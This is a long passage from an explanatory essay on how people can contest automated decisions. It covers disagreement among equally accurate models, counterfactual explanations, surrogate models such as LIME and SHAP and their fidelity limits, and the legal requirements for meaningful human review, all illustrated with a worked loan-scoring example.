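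A person may also have relevant facts that the model does not use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating could produce early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the model's inputs, but it may not be once the professor has seen the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with the extra information would on average make no more wrong decisions than an ideal model without it.

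Lenders do not have an ideal model for every fact an applicant might bring. If an applicant shows a signed contract for a better-paid job, the lender has no formula for how many points it is worth. The applicant has to argue that it matters, and somebody at the lender has to judge the argument. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation, and think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is uncertain.

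### Disagreement among equally good models

When a lender trains a model, it makes many choices that the data do not settle, such as which random numbers to start from. Other choices would have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but gave different decisions in some cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A refused applicant might reasonably ask why the lender's particular model should determine the outcome.

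Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve the applicant and 65 refuse. Whichever decision is right, at least 35 of the models are wrong about this applicant, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is 0.35. In general, the estimate is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

The bound in Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem depends on several assumptions:

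- The applicant's recorded inputs are correct.
- All the models come from the same selection process, with the same data and the same standard of performance.
- The lender's own model is in effect a random draw from that process, and the lender has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- The lender draws the comparison models at random, without regard to this applicant.

The 0.35 is the chance that a model drawn in this way decides the case wrongly, not the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. If the right decision is to refuse, the lender's model was right, even though 35 of the 100 models would not have been. The figure shows that the lender's procedure is unreliable for this applicant, which is a good reason to review the case but a weaker reason to approve the loan, especially as most of the models refused it.

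Small samples make the estimate too low on average. If the true figure is 0.35 and the lender trains only two models, the estimate will be 0 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree, which averages about 0.23. An estimate of zero does not prove that a decision is right, because all the models may make the same mistake. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical predictions, stresses that multiplicity measures consistency, not correctness. It still found multiplicity to be a serious problem, since the prediction for some patients depended on the random seed.

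Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same quantity the conflict ratio and study how to estimate it. They created artificial data in which half the cases had a 50/50 chance of either outcome, so good models should disagree about them. Ten thousand models trained on one fixed dataset disagreed far too little, while 200 models, each trained on a random resample of the data, came close to the true ratio. A lender that varied only the random seed could therefore report a conflict ratio that is too low.

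On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people. A complete search of more than two million small decision trees found conflicting predictions for 52%. These percentages include anyone for whom even one model's prediction differs from the rest, so they do not mean that half the predictions were close calls.

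Singh and Castillo (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. In their data on prison inmates, equally accurate models agreed much more than the theoretical worst case would suggest. They recommend giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender following the same rule would approve anyone whom at least one model approves. That would settle the applicant's complaint, but it could be expensive, because the lender would pay for every model's mistaken approvals.

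The assumption that the models are equally good may also be wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how to compare two models on only the cases where they disagree, using data with known outcomes. If one model does worse on those cases, the developer treats it as falsified and corrects its predictions. A lender that had done this could say that some of the 35 approving models were mistaken about people like the applicant. It would need data on enough similar past borrowers for the comparison to be meaningful.

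Frohnapfel and colleagues think that suppliers of high-risk AI systems should give their customers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio, and that customers should send cases with a high ratio to a person. They base this on the AI Act's requirement that technical documentation cover accuracy "for specific persons", but the Act adds "or groups of persons", so a supplier could argue that figures for groups are enough. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise argue that the GDPR's right to contest a decision already covers information about disagreement among models, as well as what-if access. The Court of Justice has not ruled that it does, and the right applies only to solely automated decisions. The best argument for their reading is the practical one that people without this information have little basis for contesting a decision.

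### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote ask how much a counterfactual would help with each way a decision can be wrong. It helps most with discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, that may be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision. The complaint is that the model depends on race, and a counterfactual can prove that a model depends on an input. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they set aside ethical objections and consider only whether the decision is accurate.

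But the applicant has to receive the right counterfactual. Many are true of the same decision, and an employer would rather say that another year of experience would have been enough than reveal an inadmissible reason. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that exposes such a reason, even if a smaller change would also have altered the decision. Characteristics such as race and gender have to be tested together as well as separately, because a model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

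A counterfactual is often only part of the case. Kyle Behm, a job applicant in the United States, lost opportunities because of his answers to personality tests. To show discrimination, he needed a counterfactual showing that better test results would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his bipolar disorder explained the results and had little bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs could help show that the disorder had little bearing on the work. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but no such reports would have a weaker claim.

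A model can also rely on a pattern that is generally sound but does not apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient whom a model places at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would be different if he ate meat, which makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him identify the assumption to challenge, and he can use his medical history as evidence against it. He would need to know a good deal about nutrition and blood disorders to make the connection.

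Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual chosen by the organisation is not enough, so they want to let people make a limited number of queries themselves. Behm, for example, could test his personality score and then his race. People could start with their most plausible suspicions or spread their queries across different kinds of information. Because many would not know what to ask, a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could help them, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient had not thought to mention.

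This would give up much of what made counterfactuals attractive, since case workers cost money and each answer discloses a little more about the model. Outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People could also learn how to manipulate their inputs, and the well-off would probably be best placed to do so. Limiting the number of queries reduces these risks but also makes people with valid complaints less likely to find the evidence. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable and suggest that the limit depend on what is at stake.

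## How a surrogate model is built and where it misleads

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which compares two cases, a surrogate model describes many cases at once. If a short formula reproduced the opaque model's decisions, the lender's staff could study the formula instead of the model, and might quote it to applicants. But a formula can closely match the model's outputs and still misrepresent the reasons for some of them, including the refusals that people are most likely to dispute.

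### Building a global surrogate

A global surrogate imitates the opaque model across all the cases that model handles. To build one, the lender must be able to run the opaque model but does not need to see inside it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a set of cases, usually past applicants.
2. Run each case through the opaque model and record the output. Whether the person later repaid plays no part.
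3. Train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short formula, to predict those outputs from the same inputs.
4. Compare the two models on fresh cases that the training did not use.

The fourth step matters because a simple rule can fit the training cases by luck. Suppose the lender fits a rule to only four applicants, the refused one with a debt of 10 and three successful ones with debts of 3, 5 and 9. The rule "refuse anyone with a debt of 10 or more" reproduces all four decisions. But a new applicant with a debt of 10, an income of 60 and 24 months in the job scores 52 and gets the loan, although the rule would have refused them.

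The lender also has to decide how simple the surrogate should be. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as minimising

mismatch with the opaque model + λ · complexity of the surrogate

where complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules. A small λ gives a long surrogate that matches closely, and a large λ gives a short one that matches less well. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide to explanation methods, describes this trade-off as "seemingly unavoidable".

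### Measuring fidelity

When the output is a yes or no, fidelity is the percentage of cases in which the surrogate and the opaque model agree. When the output is a score, the usual measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the two models' scores) / (sum of squared differences between the opaque model's scores and their average)

An R-squared of 1 means that the scores match exactly. At 0, the surrogate does no better than giving everybody the average score.

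Suppose the lender's surrogate is "grant the loan if I − 2D + 0.5M is at least 30", which is the true formula without the hidden deduction of 15 points. The lender tests it on 1,000 new applicants, of whom 50 earn more than 45 and have been in their job for less than a year. For 40 of those 50, the surrogate's score is at least 30 but below 45, so the surrogate approves them and the opaque model refuses them. The other ten score below 30 or at least 45, so the deduction doesn't change their outcome.

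| Applicants | Number | Same decision | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 45 and less than 12 months in the job | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everybody else | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

R-squared doesn't reveal the problem either. The surrogate's score is 15 points too high for all 50 people in the group, so the average squared difference over the 1,000 applicants is 0.05 × 225 = 11.25. If the opaque model's scores have a variance of 225 (a standard deviation of 15 points), R-squared is 1 − 11.25/225 = 0.95.

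A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the cases used to measure it. If the lender tested the surrogate only on people who had been in their job for at least a year, fidelity would be 100%. If the lender advertised to new recruits and their number grew from 50 to 200 in every thousand, with the same error rate among them, overall fidelity would fall to 84%, although neither formula had changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of cases from full equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input. Only full equivalence would rule out a hidden exception, and how hard it is to enforce depends strongly on the types of model involved.

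Percentage agreement also makes a surrogate look better than it is when most decisions are the same. If a model refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 90%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this by using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and requires a value of at least 0.8. The loan surrogate would still pass this test, with a kappa of 0.92 if the opaque model approves half of the 1,000 applicants. The lender has to measure fidelity separately for different groups to find the problem.

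Raising a surrogate's fidelity can also make it harder to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query them and write surrogates. These surrogates reached an average R-squared of 0.976, but a typical one had 128 terms. An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms reached 0.959. Liu and Yang accept that the longer description is meant for testing and that a clinician couldn't take it in at a glance; a refused borrower would struggle with a surrogate of either length.

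### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the opaque model, while accuracy measures how well a model predicts what happened. If the two models agree on 96% of cases, their accuracy can differ by up to four percentage points, and either may be the more accurate. Suppose the surrogate approves all 40 applicants on whom they disagree, and 30 of them would have repaid. The surrogate is correct for 30 and the opaque model for only ten. The surrogate is therefore the better predictor, but it still gives a wrong account of why the lender refused these people.

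A surrogate with perfect fidelity also reproduces the opaque model's mistakes. To measure how much this matters, Liu and Yang collected 601 relationships from the opaque models behind their surrogates that medical knowledge would not predict, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Most of the unexpected relationships accurately described what the models had learned, which was noise.

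### A surrogate for a single case

A global surrogate cannot explain the decisions on the 40 applicants whose outcomes it mispredicts. A local surrogate is meant to avoid this problem by imitating the opaque model only near one case. The best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), creates artificial applicants by randomly varying the real applicant's inputs. It runs them through the opaque model and gives the most weight to those closest to the real applicant. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs and reports each input's coefficient as that input's influence.

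Someone has to decide what counts as "near". The ICO notes that the right definition remains unclear and that small changes in scale can produce very different explanations. The table below illustrates this with the loan model, keeping the debt at 10 and the time in the job at six months and varying only income. It uses five evenly spaced incomes instead of random ones and weights them 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the middle one, the applicant's own income, counts most.

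| Applicant's income | Incomes tried | Coefficient of income |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 | 1 |
| 40 | 34, 37, 40, 43, 46 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 0.5 |
| 41 | 37, 39, 41, 43, 45 | 1 |
| 42 | 38, 40, 42, 44, 46 | −0.25 |

For the refused applicant, who earns €40,000, each extra thousand euros adds a full point in the first row and about a sixth of a point in the second. The second figure is lower because that row includes someone who earns €46,000 and is subject to the deduction. All the calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and the applicant would see only one of the results.

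SHAP also divides one output among the inputs, but by averaging how much the output changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others. It needs a population to compare the applicant with instead of a neighbourhood. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes SHAP as sensitive to correlated inputs and to how programs approximate the averages.

Even a perfect local fit can leave out the decisive reason. An applicant with an income of 55, a debt of 10 and four months in the job scores 55 − 20 + 2 − 15 = 22. Without the 15-point deduction the score would have been 37, enough for the loan. If LIME varies income between 51 and 59 and time in the job between one and seven months, every artificial applicant gets the same deduction. The fitted formula is exact, with coefficients of 1 for income, −2 for debt and 0.5 for each month. But the deduction becomes part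 of the formula's constant, which a list of coefficients leaves out, so this applicant would receive the same three coefficients as somebody who had no deduction.

A local surrogate can also fit worst at the case it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on artificial data and fitted local surrogates around 50 points where the network was almost evenly split between two answers. Close to those points, the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.109, about twice the 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the sampled points lay in the closest region, so the overall figure mostly reflected the surrogate's fit further away. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. These were deliberately difficult cases on a two-input problem, but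 many disputed decisions are also close calls.

The artificial cases may describe people who could not exist. When Burger varied five inputs from US census data with ordinary bell-curve noise, about 73% of the resulting people had an impossible value, usually a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not help. With LIME's own sampling and a different set of inputs, only 0.2% were impossible, though a separate test flagged 36% as unusual, compared with 10% of real people. A surrogate fitted to such cases partly describes how the model behaves on inputs that no real applicant will have.

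### Equally good surrogates that disagree

In the last two rows of the loan table, the applicants have incomes of 41 and 42. The second applicant scores one point higher and the lender refuses both loans, but the coefficient of income changes from 1 to −0.25. The first applicant would conclude that a higher income helps, and the second that it hurts.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) tested whether LIME and SHAP explain neighbouring cases in similar ways. The explanations were stable when the underlying model was linear, but varied considerably when it was a small neural network, even though the network's predictions barely changed. LIME can also give the same person different explanations on different runs, because it draws new random cases each time.

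Burger's experiments show that the problem remains and that measuring fidelity does not expose it. For 250 people in the census data, Burger fitted several local surrogates to the same model with slightly different sampling. Drawing a second sample in the same way changed the most important input for 8% of people. Shuffling the inputs, which breaks the links between them, changed it for 20%. The surrogates' fit to the model hardly differed, with average squared differences between 0.0064 and 0.0066. LIME's standard sampling changed the most important input for 90% of people, but the fit was also clearly worse, at 0.017.

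A lender could produce two surrogates that imitate its model equally well, one with debt as the main factor and the other with income. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) sensibly reports stability separately from R-squared. But it also describes high fidelity as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy, and Burger's results are evidence against that.

Some of the instability comes from the model, not the method. The coefficient for the applicant who earns 42 turns negative because the score falls by 14 points between 45 and 46. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. A developer tracing a strange output would want to see the drop. Somebody who wants to understand what generally makes borrowers reliable would want the explanation to ignore it. The refused applicant is closer to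 the developer's position, since the drop may decide the next application.

Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME at 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP at 4. They also give decision trees used as surrogates a 1, so instability is not limited to local methods. The 4 for SHAP is generous given the 2018 results. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, though the three researchers then changed every one.

### Matching outputs without matching reasons

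A surrogate can agree with the opaque model on every available case and still use different inputs. Suppose the lender also records how long people have lived at their current address, and every past applicant moved house on the day they started their job. A surrogate that counts months at the address would match the model as well as one that counts months in the job. The model ignores addresses, but nobody could tell this from the past cases. The address-based surrogate would give a false explanation to an applicant who moved last week.

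*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds the same gap when researchers study open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. Neither similar predictions nor similar internal mechanisms guaranteed that the same parts of the input drove both models' outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* therefore adds a stricter test, in which researchers alter the model so that only the components named in the surrogate rule remain, then check whether the rule still matches the model. Applicants and outside critics cannot run this test because they lack access to the model's internals.

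The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows what can happen without such access. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, and its maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression that was in effect a surrogate, predicting the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from characteristics such as age, criminal history, sex and race. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that being African American raised a person's score even after allowing for the other factors.

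Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. They plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to someone with no criminal history and no other risk factors. The lower edge of the plot should therefore trace the effect of age alone. It was curved, with each extra year lowering the score by about 0.056 up to age 33 but by only 0.021 after 50. Northpointe's documentation had also described the effect as a straight line. In the Broward data, Black defendants tended to be younger, so a regression that models age incorrectly can attribute an effect of age to race.

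The three researchers subtracted their estimate of the age effect and trained several models to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. For every model that used race, another that didn't was almost as accurate. With boosted trees, for example, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

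That conclusion rests on a reconstruction too. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, and they assumed that the score is a sum of separate contributions. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. Their comparison also does not prove that the score is independent of race, because other inputs can stand in for race, such as a question they point to about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that later analyses did not validate ProPublica's findings, but one of the three it cites is by Rudin and colleagues. ProPublica's comparison of error rates for Black and white defendants does not depend on how COMPAS calculates its scores, though Rudin and colleagues dispute what it shows.

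The safest reading is that the regression established a pattern in the scores, but neither side established the logic behind them. Without knowing that logic, Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole, could not show that an error he had found in the data behind his COMPAS score had affected the result. Even with a high-fidelity surrogate, he could have learned only the error's probable effect.

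### What a LIME result can prove

An applicant might hope to use a local surrogate against the lender. Suppose LIME shows that a higher income counted against somebody, who objects that earning more cannot make a person less likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues proved in 2026 what follows from such a conflict. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The intuition is correct, so a higher income really never lowers the chance of repayment, other things being equal.
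- LIME varies the inputs independently and only within a set distance of the applicant.
- The surrogate's average squared error is smaller than the variance of the income term, meaning the coefficient multiplied by income, over the artificial cases.

When all three hold, the opaque model's probability estimate is wrong for at least one person within that distance.

The third condition prevents people from drawing conclusions from a bad fit. The loan example illustrates it if the score stands in for the probability. For the applicant who earns 42, the coefficient is −0.25, but the surrogate's average squared error is 13.9 and the variance of the income term is only 0.33. The condition fails, so the negative coefficient doesn't support any conclusion. For an applicant who earns 46, with incomes from 44 to 48 and the same weights, the coefficient is −4. The variance is now 21.3, which exceeds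 the error of 16.7, so the condition holds. With a single input, the condition is equivalent to a local R-squared above one half.

If the intuition is right, the applicant who earns 46 can therefore conclude that the model is wrong about somebody who earns between 44 and 48. But the wrong score may be the 28 given to somebody who earns 45, not the applicant's own 14. The error may also be too small to change any decision, so this is the weakest of the four levels of contestability. The intuition may fail too, because exceptionally high incomes can go with unstable self-employment, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out. They also mention more direct ways to find such conflicts, including the individual conditional expectation plots that some supervisors recommend.

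Leonelli (2026) goes further in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that somebody who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. Leonelli is making the case for a different kind of system and slightly overstates the point. According to the theorem, a close enough fit does allow a conclusion about the model itself, though that conclusion reveals very little about the decision the person wants reversed.

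### Explanations from an interested party

So far the lender has been trying to explain its model honestly. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider what happens when it has a reason not to. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues base their warning about adversarial settings on this study. The legal debate about explanations mostly concerns such settings, but researchers tend to design the methods for cooperative ones, such as debugging a model.

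The argument does not require the lender to lie, only to choose among methods, settings and comparison groups that it could all defend as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues demonstrated how much room this leaves on standard datasets:

- Four methods applied to the same prediction by the same boosted-tree model gave markedly different explanations. SHAP gave a large share to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
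- A linear regression and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, yet their SHAP explanations differed even for a case where they agreed.
- In credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.
- SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate on breast cancer data were hard to tell apart from explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

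The last result is the most troubling for a court because it suggests that an explanation can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. These illustrations use small public datasets, so they show that the problem exists but not how often lenders would exploit it.

An outside examiner cannot easily check the choice, because even checking whether an explanation relates to the model at all requires running the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. Their argument is persuasive for regulators and auditors, but a single applicant usually cannot run the model and can only read what the lender sends.

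A rule could require the lender to register one explanation method and its settings in advance and use them for every applicant. The lender could then no longer pick whichever explanation made each decision look good. It could still register the method that made its model look best overall, so the rule would help most if someone else chose the method.

An early experiment in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) suggests that readers are unlikely to notice a misleading surrogate. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which the law students in their study had said such a model should leave out. They then showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three surrogates and asked whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

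| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate that showed race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate without race and gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate without race and gender that included factors the students considered relevant | 98.2% | 88% |

All three surrogates had nearly the same fidelity, so the students could not have used it to tell which ones were misleading. An explicit statement that the explanations were correlational, not causal, did not alert them either. With 41 people in four groups, the exact percentages are unreliable, and asking the students beforehand which inputs they objected to may have made race and gender more prominent. But the gap between about 10% and 70% or more is too wide for these problems to explain. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several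 explanations of the model interactively, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish a remedy, but the result fits the view that people learn more when they choose the questions.

The experiment shows that somebody who wants to mislead can build a high-fidelity surrogate that hides an objectionable input. The ICO's advice to choose high-fidelity tools and disclose their limits therefore protects against careless lenders, but only weakly against dishonest ones.

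### Finding errors during development

Surrogates are more useful to people who want to find faults in a model. The ICO recommends them for diagnosing and improving models, and notes that they can expose bias and overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). Bordt and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that post-hoc explanations help with debugging.

A developer can learn as much from a surrogate's failures as from its successes. If the lender's validators listed the 40 applicants the surrogate got wrong, they would see that all earned more than 45 and had been in their job for less than a year. They could then vary the income of one such applicant and find the drop between 45 and 46. The lender might then decide that the deduction is justified, or retrain the model without it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends reporting the share of cases with an acceptable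 local fit and flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

To test how well this kind of search works, Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models. Eight copies underestimated the risk of a subgroup defined by two or three conditions, much as the loan model marks down a small group. Eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and eight had an implausible jump in risk at some value of an input. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times by querying it, and returned a surrogate and a list of problems each time. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, including every underestimated subgroup. All three misses were on the copy with the smallest reversal.

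The flaws were large, and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, so these results may not apply to unexpected faults. Liu and Yang wrote a program that found all 24, but they designed it to search for exactly those problems.

The audits also produced many false leads. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that further checks did not find in the model. A development team can screen out false leads by running the model on each suspected fault before acting on it. This requires only the ability to query the model, not repayment records or patient outcomes.

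## What a human reviewer needs in order to change a decision

A human reviewer can reverse a refusal if the organisation allows it, whereas counterfactuals and surrogates only describe what the model does. How much review helps the applicant depends on when the case reaches the reviewer, what information comes with it, and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the model.

### Three points at which a person can step in

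A lender can have a person decide every case, send only selected cases to a person, or wait until an applicant objects.

| Form of review | What reaches the reviewer | What the reviewer does | What can come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the decision | The application file and the model's score | Reads the file and decides, treating the score as one piece of evidence | Approval, refusal or a request for more information |
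| Flagged cases | The same material, but only for cases that a rule picks out | Decides the flagged cases, while the model decides the rest | The same outcomes for flagged cases, and no human check on the others |
| On appeal | The original file, the refusal, and the applicant's objections and new evidence | Reconsiders a decision that the lender has already made | The refusal stands, or the lender reverses it |

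When the lender reviews only flagged cases, how it chooses those cases matters more than the reviewer's skill. If the lender in the loan example flags scores from 27 to 33 as close calls, the refused applicant, who scored 23, never reaches a reviewer. Neither does another applicant with an income of 46, a debt of 5 and six months in the job, who scores 24 but would have scored 39 without the hidden deduction. A flag based on the model's own score can miss cases in which the model is badly wrong, because their scores may be far from the threshold. Flagging cases on which equally good models disagree, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend, might catch the second applicant, provided the other models had not learned the same deduction.

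An appeal is usually the only form of review in which the applicant gets to say anything, but somebody who assumes that the computer was right will not appeal. In the UK, an organisation must act on the request within one month, or three if the case is complex, according to the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). A tenant who needed the flat sooner gains little from winning the appeal.

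### When a person's part counts in law

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people subject to a solely automated decision the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that these rights apply when the organisation relied on a contract or on the person's explicit consent. If a law authorised the automated decision instead, that law must provide the safeguards. Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must know or be able to do. European guidelines partly address this by calling for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

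The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

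The most detailed test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the result, and the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

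A human reviewer should check every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. The same reasoning applies to cases that are not flagged for review. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The decision lacks meaningful human involvement even though the customer can appeal.

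These criteria are still a draft. The ICO published them on 31 March 2026 and consulted until 29 May. Its *Technology* page, which listed guidance in development, gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 13 November the Information Commission, the ICO's successor, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). The draft gives lenders a good indication of the regulator's view, but the wording could change.

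In law, human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and serves as a safeguard for people who have received such a decision, as LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, notes that the UK safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If a lender's clerk properly considers an applicant's file before refusing the application, the applicant loses this statutory right to a human review afterwards. If the clerk only clicks "confirm" and the lender calls that involvement, the applicant gets no real review before the decision and no right to one afterwards, unless somebody disproves the lender's description.

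Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their systems as decision support. Many do, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. It cites research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and "checking" could mean anything from reopening the file to glancing at a screen.

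The law on policing is stricter in that the provisions of the UK's Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) apply the test of meaningful involvement to the reconsideration as well as to the original decision. The UK GDPR does not define human intervention, so for lenders and employers the ICO's draft, rather than the legislation, rules out a token review on appeal.

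Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the system's design. Suppliers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement should have led them to reject it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the oversight duty, along with the others for Annex III systems, but did not change it. Article 14 does not require anyone to look at each case, so a lender whose system is easy to override could comply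 and still refuse thousands of people without anyone opening their files.

Rijo reports that the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology will impose duties from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. California's test is close to the ICO's, but it requires the person to interpret the output and does not mention the system's logic.

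### What the reviewer has to work with

Under the statutes and guidance, a reviewer needs the authority to change a decision, but that authority can have little effect if using it takes more work than confirming the decision. Suppose the lender's clerk needs a manager's signature and a written justification to approve an applicant whom the model refused, but can confirm the refusal with one click. A lender that wanted real review would require the same paperwork for both outcomes.

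The ICO's criteria do not cover how much time a reviewer has for each case. LOTI and Shoosmiths say that review should be timely, but the ICO's remarks on timing concern only when the review takes place. A clerk who handles 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to see that a debt of 10 is a quarter of an income of 40 but not to check whether the figure of 10 is right. The ICO describes its list as non-exhaustive, so the final guidance could add workload as a criterion without changing the approach.

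Competence is harder to specify when the model is opaque. If understanding the system's "logic" means following how it reached a score, no reviewer of a large tree ensemble meets the draft test, and every decision the ensemble supports is solely automated. The ICO probably does not intend this, since for reviews on appeal it lists an understanding of outputs, limitations and risks, but not of "logic". Leaving out "logic" does not solve the problem, however, because the ICO also says that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to fully explain or challenge the outcome.

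A more realistic standard comes from Huq, who argues that a public official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The argument rests on the duty in English law to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, which is named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to go ahead with replacing them. He believed the council could not select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not established whether it could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so he lacked the information he needed to call the council unreasonable.

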